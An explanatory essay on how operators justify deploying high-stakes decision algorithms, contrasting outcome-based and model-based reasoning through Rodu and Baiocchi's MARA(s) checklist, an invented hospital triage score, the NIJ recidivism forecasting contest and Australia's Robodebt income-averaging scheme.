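# Deciding whether to deploy a high-stakes algorithm: evidence from outcomes and arguments from the model

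## Two ways to justify putting an algorithm to work

A high-stakes decision algorithm is a rule, score or model that makes or influences decisions about a person's health, liberty, income or physical safety. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, lenders to grant or refuse credit, and driverless cars to drive. They range from rules short enough to fit on an index card to neural networks, which combine simple calculations using millions of adjustable numbers, too many for anyone to read through. The operator is the organisation that uses the algorithm. The decision subjects are the people it makes decisions about and anyone those decisions put at risk.

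An operator needs an argument that the algorithm is fit for the job. Outcome reasoning justifies an algorithm by comparing its predictions or decisions with what happened afterward, without examining how it works. Model reasoning justifies it before use by showing that its structure fits what people know and believe about the problem.

### A triage score

In an invented example, an emergency department wants a score to help nurses decide which arriving patients should see a doctor at once. The score uses a patient's age, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level to estimate the chance that the patient will deteriorate within a day, meaning die or need intensive care.

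That number is a prediction. The hospital then decides how to act on it, for instance by sending everyone above 10% to the front of the queue. A good prediction can still lead to a bad decision, because acting on it assumes that the action will help. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology* (2022) makes this point about a model from the AI company DeepMind that in effect recommended clinical observation in 2.7% of cases. The recommendation implies that observing those patients will improve their outcomes. Observation could plausibly help doctors notice trouble earlier, but that explanation comes from people rather than from the model.

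An error is a mismatch between the prediction and what happens. The triage score can miss a patient who then deteriorates. It can also raise a false alarm for a patient who would have been fine, which pushes someone else back in the queue.

The score may also come from a black box, an algorithm whose workings people cannot examine. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates three causes. A company or a state may keep the workings secret. The audience may lack the technical skill to read them. Or the algorithm may be so complex, because of its kind and size, that even its builders cannot follow it. A court order can end secrecy and a hired expert can make up for missing skill, but neither helps much with complexity.

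### Breiman's two cultures

The contrast between the two arguments grew out of a dispute among statisticians. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided the profession into two cultures. Members of the data modeling culture assumed a mathematical form for the process that produced their data, such as a straight-line relation plus random noise, estimated the unknown numbers in it, and checked how well the result fit. Breiman placed 98% of statisticians in this culture and himself among the other 2%, who treated the process as unknown, looked for any function that predicted well, and judged it by its accuracy on new cases.

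Breiman had come to this view as a consultant. In one project, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, he worked on detecting chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, the patterns of fragments produced when a machine breaks the compounds up. The agency had 30,000 compounds of known structure. Breiman trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes–no questions, on 25,000 of them and tested it on the other 5,000. It was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. An earlier project, to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels twelve hours ahead, had more than 450 weather variables over seven years. It failed on the two years set aside for testing, with too many false alarms.

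Breiman also had evidence that a model can fit well and still be wrong. In a simulated problem with seven input variables, the standard tests of fit did not reject a linear model until the true relation was extremely nonlinear. Models that fit about equally well can also differ on which variables matter. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30 candidates, and many of the resulting equations will generally have an error within 1% of the lowest. This is a problem for model reasoning because a hospital could inspect a triage formula, find it sensible, and never learn that a formula implying a different medical explanation fitted the same records just as well.

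David Cox, another leading statistician, replied in the same issue. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a purely empirical black box is sometimes the better choice, and suggested short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting as likely examples. But people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data. Cox's example was the future course of Britain's epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease. He argued that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Many high-stakes uses of algorithms resemble the epidemic case more than flood forecasting.

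In *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021), Hooker and Mentch called the line between the two sorts of model "arbitrary and unnecessary". This looks right as a claim about algorithms, and Breiman's own projects support it. His failed ozone forecaster was a set of large linear regressions, the data modeler's favourite tool, but he judged it by test accuracy. His chlorine tree used 1,500 questions that drew on chemists' knowledge of what chlorine looks like in a spectrum. But the ways of arguing for an algorithm still differ, whichever algorithm it is.

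### The common task framework

By the time Breiman wrote, machine-learning researchers had already adopted his preferred test in the common task framework, a contest that ranks algorithms by one agreed score on shared data, part of which the organisers hold back for the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the framework to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had funded a good deal of early artificial intelligence research that often failed to deliver what it promised. In 1966, for example, two researchers with strong DARPA support set a group of students to build a large part of a visual system over one summer. DARPA adopted the framework in the late 1980s to check whether the research it funded was making progress.

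The statisticians Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, list five features of such a contest:

- Someone has curated the data and placed them in a repository.
- The data are static, so every contestant works from the same material.
- The task is well defined, for example predicting an outcome from a given list of inputs.
- Everyone agrees on the measure of success.
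- The evaluation data stay out of the contestants' reach.

Outside the major competitions the last feature is often a matter of honour, since the analyst has the evaluation data to hand.

Contests of this kind have been very productive. Nobody has to prove a theorem or settle an argument about mechanisms, and any two algorithms can compete, however differently they work. The protein-structure models recognized by a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry became well known through one of these contests. An analyst whose algorithm does badly in a contest can adjust it and try again with little harm done, but in an emergency department a bad prediction can harm a patient.

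### Naming the arguments

Rodu and Baiocchi, whose paper appeared in *Observational Studies* in 2023, coined the terms "outcome reasoning" and "model reasoning". They regard the common task framework as the most prominent form of outcome reasoning, and they think many disputes about black boxes arise because one side asks about the model and the other answers with scores. They also observe that outcome reasoning is the only data-based argument available for a black box of any kind. A company that wants to keep its formula secret can still cite a score, and without that option it might have a harder time finding buyers.

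Suppose the triage score is a simple sum of points. The model argument for using it is that people can examine the formula before release. Rodu and Baiocchi describe two checks: whether the model's errors behave as its assumptions require, and whether the fitted numbers agree with what people believe about the problem. If the weight on breathing rate came out negative, so that a patient gasping for air counted as safer, a nurse could object before the score was used on any patient. Because doctors can trace how each measurement changes the total, they could also ask what the formula would do in a heatwave, which the old records do not contain.

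In the outcome argument for a working score, the hospital reports that over six months the score flagged most of the patients who went on to deteriorate. People can follow that without understanding the formula, but the hospital can't produce the figure until the score has been sorting patients for six months. Rodu and Baiocchi consider this timing an important distinction between the two arguments, because people can debate a model in detail before release but can assess live outcomes only after the algorithm has made its predictions. Silent running, in which the algorithm runs on current cases while its output is withheld from those who decide, reduces this difference a little. It produces fresh predictions to check, though nobody has acted on them.

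In their account, whether the outcome argument is good enough depends on the problem. It matters whether people can compare predictions with outcomes, correct the algorithm in time, tolerate its errors in the meantime, and accept that it may contradict their beliefs.

Baiocchi and Rodu (2021), in *Reasoning Using Data*, add a third kind, warranted reasoning, which they define through the examples of randomised trials and sampling. In both, investigators use chance in gathering the data, and that procedure justifies the conclusion. If a hospital randomly chooses which patients the score will sort, investigators can conclude, without a theory of how the score works, that any difference between the groups too large to be due to chance must come from the score and what staff did with it.

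### What a contest score supports

Suppose the hospital compares two scores on the held-back records of 10,000 past patients, 200 of whom deteriorated. Each score can flag 1,000 patients, and a rule that never flags anybody serves as a reference.

| Rule | Deteriorating patients flagged | Missed | False alarms | All errors, counted equally | Penalty if one miss counts as 50 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
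| Score A | 160 | 40 | 840 | 880 | 2,840 |
| Score B | 150 | 50 | 850 | 900 | 3,350 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 10,000 |

If all errors count equally, the rule that does nothing performs best. A beats it only after someone decides how many false alarms are as bad as one missed patient, and that number cannot be determined from the records.

In general terms the contest computes what Freiesleben and Zezulka call the empirical error:

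R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the algorithm, xᵢ the measurements of patient i, yᵢ what happened to that patient, ℓ the penalty for a mismatch and n the number of held-back patients. For A, with the fifty-to-one penalty, the average penalty on the held-back patients is 0.284. The hospital wants to know the expected error, which is the average penalty over an endless supply of new patients. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify inferring the expected error from the held-back average. The held-back data must be independent of the algorithm, the cases must be independent draws from a single unchanging population, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough.

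Each condition can fail in practice. Contestants who keep resubmitting gradually learn the quirks of the test set. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* points out that nobody knows how much test-like material is already in the training data of models trained on web text. The test set in the invented contest may also be too small. With only 200 deteriorating patients, A's 80% detection rate and B's 75% each have a standard error of about three percentage points, so A's lead may be luck unless the two scores miss nearly the same patients.

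The hardest condition to meet is that the population stays the same, because a released algorithm is used on new patients, often in new places. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a framework for clinicians, warns that held-out data from the same source almost always overstate real-world performance. One reason is that a shortcut that works on the training records also works on the held-out ones. *Stop comparing spells* (2026), a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, describes how neural networks that were supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. That shortcut also improves scores on a test set from the same hospitals.

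A well-run contest can establish at most that, in Rodu and Baiocchi's words, "Algorithm A performs better than Algorithm B on these data sets." That result doesn't justify releasing A, because both algorithms might be poor and the contest didn't compare them with the nurses who do the triage now.

Rodu and Baiocchi describe a similar case in which a county court holds a contest for a tool to predict reoffending. Company A wins with an extremely complex algorithm, Company B comes second with a secret one, and Company C comes third with a method based on linear regression that it will publish. The court picks A. Defence lawyers and prisoner advocates can examine only C's entry, and Rodu and Baiocchi think A's probably has to be disqualified if those people have moral objections that nobody can check against its workings. Being readable isn't enough to justify deploying C's formula, which still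 has to survive the debate that publication makes possible.

### Held-back score, live record, trial

The 80% in the table comes from patients the hospital treated under its old queue. A live record consists of the outcomes observed after an algorithm has begun to affect real decisions, so it is different evidence even when it yields a figure with the same name.

Suppose the hospital releases A and, generously, that the next 10,000 patients are just like the last. A flags 160 who would have deteriorated in the old queue. Doctors see them early and prevent 60 of those deteriorations. The live record now contains 100 flagged patients who deteriorated, 40 whom the score missed, and 900 apparent false alarms. A's detection rate has dropped from 80% to 71% because the treatment worked. If the early visits had prevented nothing, the rate would have stayed at 80%. The court has a worse problem,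 because once a judge has jailed a defendant because of a high score, nobody can find out whether that person would have offended.

A trial needs a comparison group. If the hospital randomly assigns 20,000 such patients, half to the score and half to the old queue, it should find about 140 deteriorations in the score group and 200 in the other. The difference of 60 is the combined benefit of the score, the 10% threshold and the doctor's earlier visit. The hospital can't get that number from the held-back score or the live record, because neither includes patients who went without the score over the same months. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from A's formula, or whether B, or a nurse with a shorter queue, would have done as well.

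## Four questions to ask about the decision first

The hospital can get a live record or a trial only by letting the score sort patients, so it first has to decide whether learning from results is acceptable for this problem. Rodu and Baiocchi wrote a checklist for that decision, called MARA(s). The capital letters stand for four features of a prediction problem (measurement, adaptability, resilience and agnosis), and the s stands for the stakeholders, who judge whether the problem has those features. They go through the list before an analyst fits a model or looks at a test score. They don't need statistics for this, because the features belong to the problem and not to any algorithm.

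The list grew out of the common task framework, in which the organisers already have the right answers, contestants can fail and try again with little consequence, and nobody has to approve of how the winning entry works. The four features describe live problems that come close to those conditions. Mark Liberman, a linguist who read an early draft, reminded Rodu and Baiocchi that the original contests were far from live use. They began as a way to manage research on problems two or three decades from a practical solution. Their designers thought it "a mistake to try to measure what you actually care about", but a court or a hospital has to measure what it cares about.

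### What each feature means

Measurement is whether people can compare predictions with actual outcomes once the algorithm is in use. Here x* is what the algorithm receives about a new case, f(x*) is its prediction and y* is what then happens. The operator needs an agreed distance between prediction and outcome, g(y*, f(x*)), and a way to keep tracking it. For example, a triage score might give a patient a 10% chance of deteriorating, with g as the squared difference. The distance is then (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 if the patient deteriorates (y* = 1) and (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01 if the patient stays well (y* = 0). One patient's result is little evidence of how accurate the score is, so the hospital would track the average distance over many patients.

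An online shop that recommends products passes the measurement test. It sees whether a customer ignored a recommendation, or took it and gave the product a high or low rating. It never finds out about the products it didn't recommend, but it has plenty of others to sell, so missing a customer's favourite does little harm. A court that jails everyone above a cutoff on a reoffending score fails the test, because it never finds out whether the people it jailed would have reoffended if released, and a mistake there can keep someone in prison needlessly. Rodu and Baiocchi regard measurement as the most basic of the four features and write that using a black box without it "requires faith".

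An indirect measure is sometimes enough. For example, a high-frequency trading desk may want to predict how the prices of different stocks will move together at a given instant. Nobody can check that prediction directly, but the desk can see whether its holdings gain value.

Adaptability is whether people can correct the algorithm quickly enough for its past errors to help with later cases. The trading desk passes this test because it gets new prices all day. A forecaster of US presidential elections may fail it, because voters' priorities may have changed so much by the next election that the last one's errors are of little use. A problem can also fail the test because the algorithm changes what it is supposed to predict. If a lender favors applicants with few credit cards, applicants will start closing accounts, and the number of cards they hold may no longer predict repayment as it did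 before. Policy analysts call this effect Goodhart's law, among other names.

An operator who can change an algorithm quickly may still be unable to repair it. In an earlier version of the paper, Rodu and Baiocchi describe four things analysts usually do when a black box fails. They can have a human override it, which gives up much of the speed and scale that made the algorithm attractive. They can retrain it on more data, though they may struggle to know which data to use, since a black box may treat a person aged 36 and a person aged 36.1 quite differently. They can swap in another algorithm, or force a fixed answer for the inputs that caused trouble. Except with the human override, they can find out whether the repair worked only by putting the algorithm back into use and waiting. Each of these corrections is therefore another untested release, and an operator that retrains every week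 hasn't necessarily learned anything from last week's patients.

Resilience is whether those concerned can tolerate the errors that accumulate while the algorithm is being judged. The trading desk passes this test again if it has large reserves, because it can keep operating while it loses money. A problem fails it when a single error may mean a death or a wrongful imprisonment. Rodu and Baiocchi suggest comparing the reserves of the group that deploys the algorithm with the harm its errors cause. That works for traders, who lose their own money, but works badly for a hospital or a court, which may have large reserves while somebody else is harmed by the errors, unless the law makes the operator compensate them.

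A decision has agnosis if those concerned can accept an algorithm that may conflict with their factual or moral beliefs. Choosing which of three advertisements to show each website visitor meets this condition if the site's owner only wants sales and doesn't care why the choices work. Credit scoring doesn't meet it for anyone who believes that race should play no part in the score. Factual beliefs matter too, since people who know that taller people tend to eat more will distrust an algorithm that lowers its calorie prediction as height increases.

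### One failure is enough

If a problem has all four features, the operator can release an algorithm based on an outcome argument and keep monitoring its error. If it lacks even one, Rodu and Baiocchi call for model reasoning before release.

This strict rule follows from how the outcome argument works. The operator releases the algorithm, compares its predictions with results, corrects what went wrong and continues using it. The operator can't make that comparison without measurement, and it comes too late to help if the algorithm isn't adaptable. If people can't tolerate the errors made along the way, a better algorithm next year won't make up for them. Even excellent outcome data can't compensate for a failure on agnosis, because a low error rate doesn't resolve an objection to how the algorithm reaches its answers.

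In practice, the rule will give the same answer for most high-stakes problems. Nearly any decision about health or liberty fails the resilience test for somebody, usually the person it concerns, so the result depends heavily on whether that person took part in the assessment.

### It depends on whom you ask

Rodu and Baiocchi write MARA(s), where s is the group looking at the problem, because two groups may answer the four questions differently for the same problem. Their plainest example compares the trading desk with someone who manages a family's wealth. The family may want to check that the algorithm fits what they believe about markets and doesn't buy things they find unethical, so the problem fails agnosis for them. They may also be unable to wait out a run of losses.

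Another of the paper's examples is a system that replaces a telephone nurse for mild symptoms and advises callers whether to seek further help. A health administrator sees the outcomes of many patients, can adjust the system, and may well conclude that all four features are present. A single caller, though, has no diagnosis to compare the advice with, because the system is meant to avoid the need for one. The prediction is also one-shot for that caller, so improving the system next month doesn't help someone it has already told to stay at home.

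The table collects the verdicts in their examples. A dash means that they give no separate verdict.

| Problem | Who judges it | Measurement | Adaptability | Resilience | Agnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Desk with large reserves | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Trading | Family | – | – | May fail | Fail |
| Mild symptoms | Administrator | May pass | May pass | May pass | May pass |
| Mild symptoms | One patient | Fail | Fail | – | – |
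| Reoffending | Public defenders, prisoner advocates | Fail for anyone jailed | Open question | Likely fail | Likely fail |

The patient's reason for judging that the problem fails on adaptability seems too broad. Almost every decision happens only once for the person it affects, so by this reasoning any problem fails as soon as a decision subject joins the discussion. Yet a patient might sensibly prefer a system that has learned from a million earlier callers, even though nobody will correct it in time for her. She gets no benefit from an error in her own case, but that is a complaint about fairness more than about whether past errors are informative.

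Rodu and Baiocchi don't say who should take part, which they think needs a separate theory. They do suggest that excluded people can say, "I should have been a stakeholder when the problem was being defined."

### The county court

In Rodu and Baiocchi's most detailed example, a county court holds a contest for an algorithm. Company A wins with a very complex one, beating Company B's secret algorithm and Company C's published linear regression. Rodu and Baiocchi remark in passing that they aren't sure a court should have such a tool at all.

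Some objections concern how the court ran the contest. Somebody chose the data, the task and the measure of success, and judges, prosecutors, politicians and police would probably choose differently from public defenders, victims' families and prisoner advocates. Much of the public argument about reoffending scores has been of this type, especially over whether they make more errors for one racial group than another. A company can respond by entering again with a better score on a better measure. The framework produces four questions that it can't answer that way:

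1. Once the court is using the algorithm, how would anyone know that it was wrong about a particular defendant above the cutoff?
2. If a recession or a pandemic changes how often people reoffend, could the court train a new algorithm before conditions shift again?
3. What does a right or a wrong prediction cost the defendant, and would the defendant find that cost reasonable?
4. Criminal law cares why people act, which is part of the difference between murder and negligent homicide. Does a court that takes away someone's liberty owe them more of a reason than a high predicted probability?

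Company A does badly here because nobody understands its algorithm well enough to predict what it would do in a recession or explain why it rates a defendant as dangerous. B's staff may be able to reason about their algorithm, but the defendant's lawyer can't and has to trust the company. A lawyer can find the coefficient for unemployment in C's formula, consider how a recession would affect it, and argue in public about whether it belongs there.

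But openness only helps with some of the questions. It doesn't reduce the harm of a wrongful imprisonment to the person imprisoned. Even if the court did everything Rodu and Baiocchi ask and chose C after a long public debate, it would still have no way to check C's predictions about the people it locks up. Model reasoning gives the court a basis for believing those predictions in advance, but that basis is only as good as the beliefs people brought to the debate.

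### A real reoffending contest

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, held a contest much like this one, which attracted more than 70 teams. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest. The data covered more than 25,000 people released on parole in the state of Georgia, and the organisers held back 30% of them for the test. Teams forecast each person's probability of arrest for a new crime in the first, second and third years. The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. They also calculated what some very simple forecasts would have scored.

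| Forecast for men in their first year on parole | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0.2500 |
| The average arrest rate for everyone | 0.2148 |
| The average rate for the person's sex and age group | 0.2106 |
| The average rate for the person's sex, race and age group | 0.2100 |
| Fourth-placed small business | 0.1922 |
| First-placed large business | 0.1900 |

In Rodu and Baiocchi's story, the winner is noticeably better than the runner-up, so the court gives up some performance by refusing it. In Georgia the loss might have been small, because the best entry beat the best simple table by about a tenth and the prizewinners were close together. *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 of the winners' papers and found that simpler models did about as well as complex, finely tuned ones. It advises agencies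 to prefer simple models with transparent results. *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (2025), by one of the winning teams, likewise reports that many different models in the team's own search predicted almost equally well.

This is good evidence that complexity adds little on such data, but weaker evidence for formulas that a defence lawyer could read. Seventeen of the 25 teams used decision trees, but most of them used methods that combine a large number of trees into one forecast, which makes them hard to read. Only seven teams used regression.

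The gaps weren't always tiny either. The largest was for men in the second year, where the best winning score was 8.5% better than the worst. To show the scale, White and colleagues imagine one model that is certain and right about everybody, and another that is identical except that it gives 269 of the 4,718 men a 50% chance. They consider a difference of that size too small to matter in practice, though they admit that researchers have no agreed threshold. It might still matter to a parole officer who supervises some of those 269 men.

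The contest also shows why agnosis needs a question of its own. The organisers counted any forecast of 50% or more as a prediction of arrest, and they reduced a team's score if its false alarms fell more heavily on Black or on white parolees. None of the simple tables gave anyone a forecast that high, so they produced no false alarms and, as White and colleagues report, no fairness penalty. Yet one of the tables used race directly. Someone who believes race has no place in a parole decision would reject that table whatever its penalty, and could point out that leaving race out raised the error for men only from 0.2100 to 0.2106.

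Everyone in the Georgia data was out of prison, so the organisers could see who was arrested again. A parole office that uses the forecasts to decide how often to visit people can keep checking them this way, though arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If a judge uses the same forecasts to decide whom to jail, nobody can see whether the people jailed would have been arrested if they had been free. The algorithm, the data and the Brier score are the same in both cases, but only the parole office can measure outcomes for everyone it scores. An operator therefore has to classify the decision it intends to make, and to do so again if it uses an existing score for a new purpose.

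### When a feature is partly there

Rodu and Baiocchi accept that a pass-or-fail judgement is often too crude, and they sketch a graded version using a 2018 Pew Research Center study, *There’s a large gender gap in congressional Facebook posts about sexual misconduct*. The study analysed 44,792 posts by members of Congress and found that 72% of the women and 37% of the men had posted about sexual misconduct. According to Rodu and Baiocchi, the researchers labelled about 500 posts by hand, trained a classifier on them, ran it on the rest and spot-checked a few.

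Strictly, this study fails on measurement, because the classifier was meant to avoid the need to read the posts. Yet most people would think the method was fine. Rodu and Baiocchi consider three explanations: the available forms of model reasoning would have been less powerful, the result surprised nobody, and a mistake would have done little harm. They consider the last the most important. If the study could have moved millions of dollars away from people in need, a lack of better alternatives and an unsurprising result wouldn't have excused leaving some 44,000 posts unchecked.

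Resilience determines how much the researchers have to check. If people can tolerate errors, a small spot check is enough. The researchers have to check more as the consequences of errors get worse, and if people can tolerate no errors, somebody has to read every post. Human labelling is slow and expensive, but Rodu and Baiocchi regard it as a competitive choice when lives or large resources are at stake.

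Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of posts. If the researchers check 100 at random, their estimate of the error rate will usually be within about six percentage points of the truth. If they check 900, it will usually be within two. The framework indicates whether to check more or fewer posts, but not how many, so someone still has to decide whether six points is close enough. The researchers also need to check whether the error rate differs between groups. If the classifier misses men's posts more often than women's, it will exaggerate the gap between them, and a few spot checks are unlikely to reveal the uneven errors.

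How good a substitute measure has to be can also depend on how much harm an error could do. In the earlier version of the paper, Rodu and Baiocchi discuss chatbots, for which nobody can list all the acceptable replies, and suggest that complaints and abandoned conversations could stand in for a direct measure of quality. That seems good enough for a chatbot that helps people choose a sofa, but not for one that gives medical advice, because a user may be happy with a confident wrong answer.

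Even measuring every outcome doesn't settle whether to deploy an algorithm when cases arrive one by one. Pew had all its posts at once and could check as many as it liked before publishing. An emergency department acts on each prediction before it learns the outcome, so it can have a complete record of its errors and still find them intolerable.

### Objections

The framework has had little outside discussion. Rodu and Baiocchi are still presenting it, including in *When are "Black box" algorithms justified?* (2025), at a session on forensic algorithms at the World Statistics Congress. Published criticism that addresses MARA(s) by name is hard to find, so the objections have to come mostly from the framework's own examples.

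The obvious weakness is the lack of thresholds, which Rodu and Baiocchi concede. They offer a language for debate and expect that the people involved will often be able to put rough numbers on the features. That may be enough when everyone argues in good faith. But an operator that has already paid for an algorithm can call its problem resilient, and a critic has no threshold to cite in response. It would be easier to hold the operator to its word if it had to write down, before release, how many extra missed patients or wrongly jailed defendants it would accept, and whom it had asked.

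The rule has a more serious gap. When a problem fails the outcome test, the rule calls for model reasoning, but the failure doesn't show that a good model argument exists. Rodu and Baiocchi run into this with the symptom checker, where they know of no effective algorithm that would support model reasoning. The operator can't justify the system by its results or its structure, so the remaining option is the nurse on the telephone. Rodu and Baiocchi clearly don't think every problem needs an algorithm, since they allow for human labelling in the Pew example and doubt the wisdom of the court's tool. It would be better to add not using an algorithm to the rule as a third result.

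*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) sketches a protocol for discussing whether to develop and use a predictive algorithm in the first place. The paper warns that completing this discussion isn't enough to justify the algorithm, and that organisations should keep returning to the question because the conditions that justified an algorithm may change.

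The choice between outcomes and model also leaves out randomised trials, which Baiocchi and Rodu treat elsewhere as a separate kind of reasoning. A trial gives an operator whose only problem is measurement an option that the rule doesn't mention. In the advertising example, a visitor sees only one advertisement, so no one can observe how that visitor would have responded to the other two. But if the site gives every advertisement some chance of appearing to every visitor, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ all strictly between 0 and 1, it can estimate the average effect of each on visitors of a given type. A hospital could test its triage score the same way, provided patients can tolerate the errors made during the trial. A trial won't satisfy people whose objection is moral, and an ethics board may refuse one in which a black box assigns the patients. Rodu and Baiocchi add that drug regulators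 typically want a mechanism as well as a trial, though this point is more contested.

Agnosis poses its own difficulty because it covers both factual and moral beliefs. If nurses believe a symptom is harmless and the score counts it as a sign of danger, either the nurses or the score is wrong, and good enough evidence should change the nurses' minds. If a defendant believes the court shouldn't punish him for his neighbours' crimes, accurate predictions are no reason for him to change his mind. An operator that gives both kinds of belief a veto will sometimes protect a mistake, but one that gives neither a veto will override people's rights whenever the results look good. The people going through the list would do well to record whether each objection rests on a factual or a moral belief.

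Finally, the framework pays little attention to the errors of the people who make these decisions now. Judges who jail people without using a score also fail on measurement, for the same reason, and nobody can inspect how a judge reached a decision. The defendant does get reasons and a right of appeal, which partly addresses agnosis, but people seldom ask whether they could tolerate the judge's accumulated errors.

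Suppose triage nurses working without the score identify 130 of the 200 patients who will deteriorate, and the score identifies 160. If the hospital rejects the score because a missed patient may die, it will keep missing 70 patients instead of 40. Rodu and Baiocchi could fairly reply that resilience rules out only unjustified use, so the hospital is free to make a model argument and then release the score. They could also say that the nurses' failures are familiar, while a black box may fail suddenly and in a way nobody expected. But the relevant comparison is still between the score's 40 misses and the nurses' 70.

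The totals aren't enough to make the decision either. The nurses might have caught 15 of the 40 patients the score misses. In that case, switching to the score would catch 45 patients the nurses overlook but miss 15 they would have sent straight to a doctor.

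## Who bears the errors and who gets a say

A hospital that weighs 40 missed patients against 70 is counting errors that happen to other people. Most operators are in this position, and an error rate that is tolerable for them can be ruinous for a person subject to the algorithm's decisions.

Suppose a benefits agency runs an algorithm on 100,000 claimants a year. The algorithm wrongly stops payments to 1% of them, and each loses $3,000 before the agency corrects the mistake. If the agency repays all 1,000 people, the errors cost it $3 million, or 0.3% of a $1 billion budget. The agency can also plan for this cost if the errors are independent, because the number of people affected then has a standard deviation of about 31, and the total cost will nearly always fall between $2.8 million and $3.2 million.

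A claimant can't rely on such an average. Her expected loss is $30, but she has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $3,000. If she has $500 in the bank, a $3,000 loss will make her miss the rent, and a refund next year won't undo an eviction. The problem may therefore pass the resilience test for the agency but fail it for the claimant.

The example generously assumes that the agency finds its errors and pays for them, and that its errors are independent of one another. If nobody complains, the agency records each wrongly stopped payment as a saving. Software also applies one rule to everybody, so a mistake in the rule affects everyone in similar circumstances at once, and probably again the following year.

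Rodu and Baiocchi ask who is accountable when an operator releases an algorithm because it did best on test data and its errors then lead to something terrible. The justification depended on technical judgements that only the analyst could make, such as whether the test data were adequate. Other people can hardly share responsibility for errors they had no way to question. Rodu and Baiocchi therefore want the people concerned to agree before the errors start to accumulate.

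### How Robodebt created debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services took a person's income for a longer period from tax office records, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. The calculation was easy to understand because it used only division and subtraction.

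For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 in total. She might then lose her job and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights would give A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

The size of the resulting debt depends on the income test. For Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* gives the 2017 rates. A single person aged 22 or over without children received A$538.80 a fortnight and could earn A$104 before losing any of it. The benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. Klapdor, in *Raising the allowance income free area*, describes the same two-stage test with the lower thresholds of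 a few years before. At an income of A$1,000 the reduction is:

(254 − 104) × 0.50 + (1,000 − 254) × 0.60 = 75.00 + 447.60 = A$522.60

By this calculation she was entitled to A$16.20 a fortnight instead of A$538.80. Over 13 fortnights that makes a false debt of A$6,793.80, out of the A$7,004.40 she had received.

If r(y) is the reduction at an income of y, yₜ is what the person earned in fortnight t, and ȳ is their average fortnightly income, the error from averaging is the sum of r(ȳ) − r(yₜ) over the fortnights on benefits. It is zero for anyone whose income never varies, but can be positive or negative for others. Someone who earns A$200 every second fortnight averages A$100, which is under the threshold, so averaging would miss the A$48 reduction due in each working fortnight. An official who checked only the total across all recipients might therefore have found that some errors cancelled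 out, without learning that one person's debt was overstated by A$6,793.80 and others' debts were understated.

### What the government could have known

The formula is safe only if most recipients have steady incomes, and the government held the records needed to check this. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed them for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. In his account, republished by Austaxpolicy, fewer than 3% of people on youth payments who had earnings had a stable income over the financial year, compared with around 5% of those on Newstart. Among those whose incomes varied, more than 80% had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

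Whiteford's data run to 2019, so officials could not have had all of them at the start, but the data begin in 2010–11. Governments had also spent decades encouraging recipients to take casual and part-time work. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement, Murphy (2021) concluded that the problem "should have been obvious" to senior public servants and the responsible minister.

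The legal objection was raised just as early. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law required actual fortnightly income. Separate policy advice warned that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the royal commission on what happened next. In February 2015, a briefing told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By March, the Cabinet proposal had stopped mentioning averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The measure was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

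So a responsible official could have rejected averaging alone as a basis for debts before the first letter went out, either by reading the advice or by working through one example like the one above. The court declared in 2021 that a debt was invalid if it rested only on averaged tax data, with no other evidence that the person had earned a steady income. Some recipients had been overpaid, but a debt based only on averaging was invalid even if the amount happened to be correct.

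### Leaving recipients to disprove it

The department wrote to people about the discrepancy and asked them to explain it, so the system's defenders could say that averaging was only a first step. But explaining it could mean finding payslips from a casual job held years before, because the scheme covered years back to 2010–11. People who didn't supply enough information received a debt, which the government could recover from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

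Computerworld's *Ombudsman*, a 2017 news report, explains that the scheme was efficient mainly because individuals had to provide information that the department would otherwise have requested from employers. The department saved work by shifting it to people who were less able to do it.

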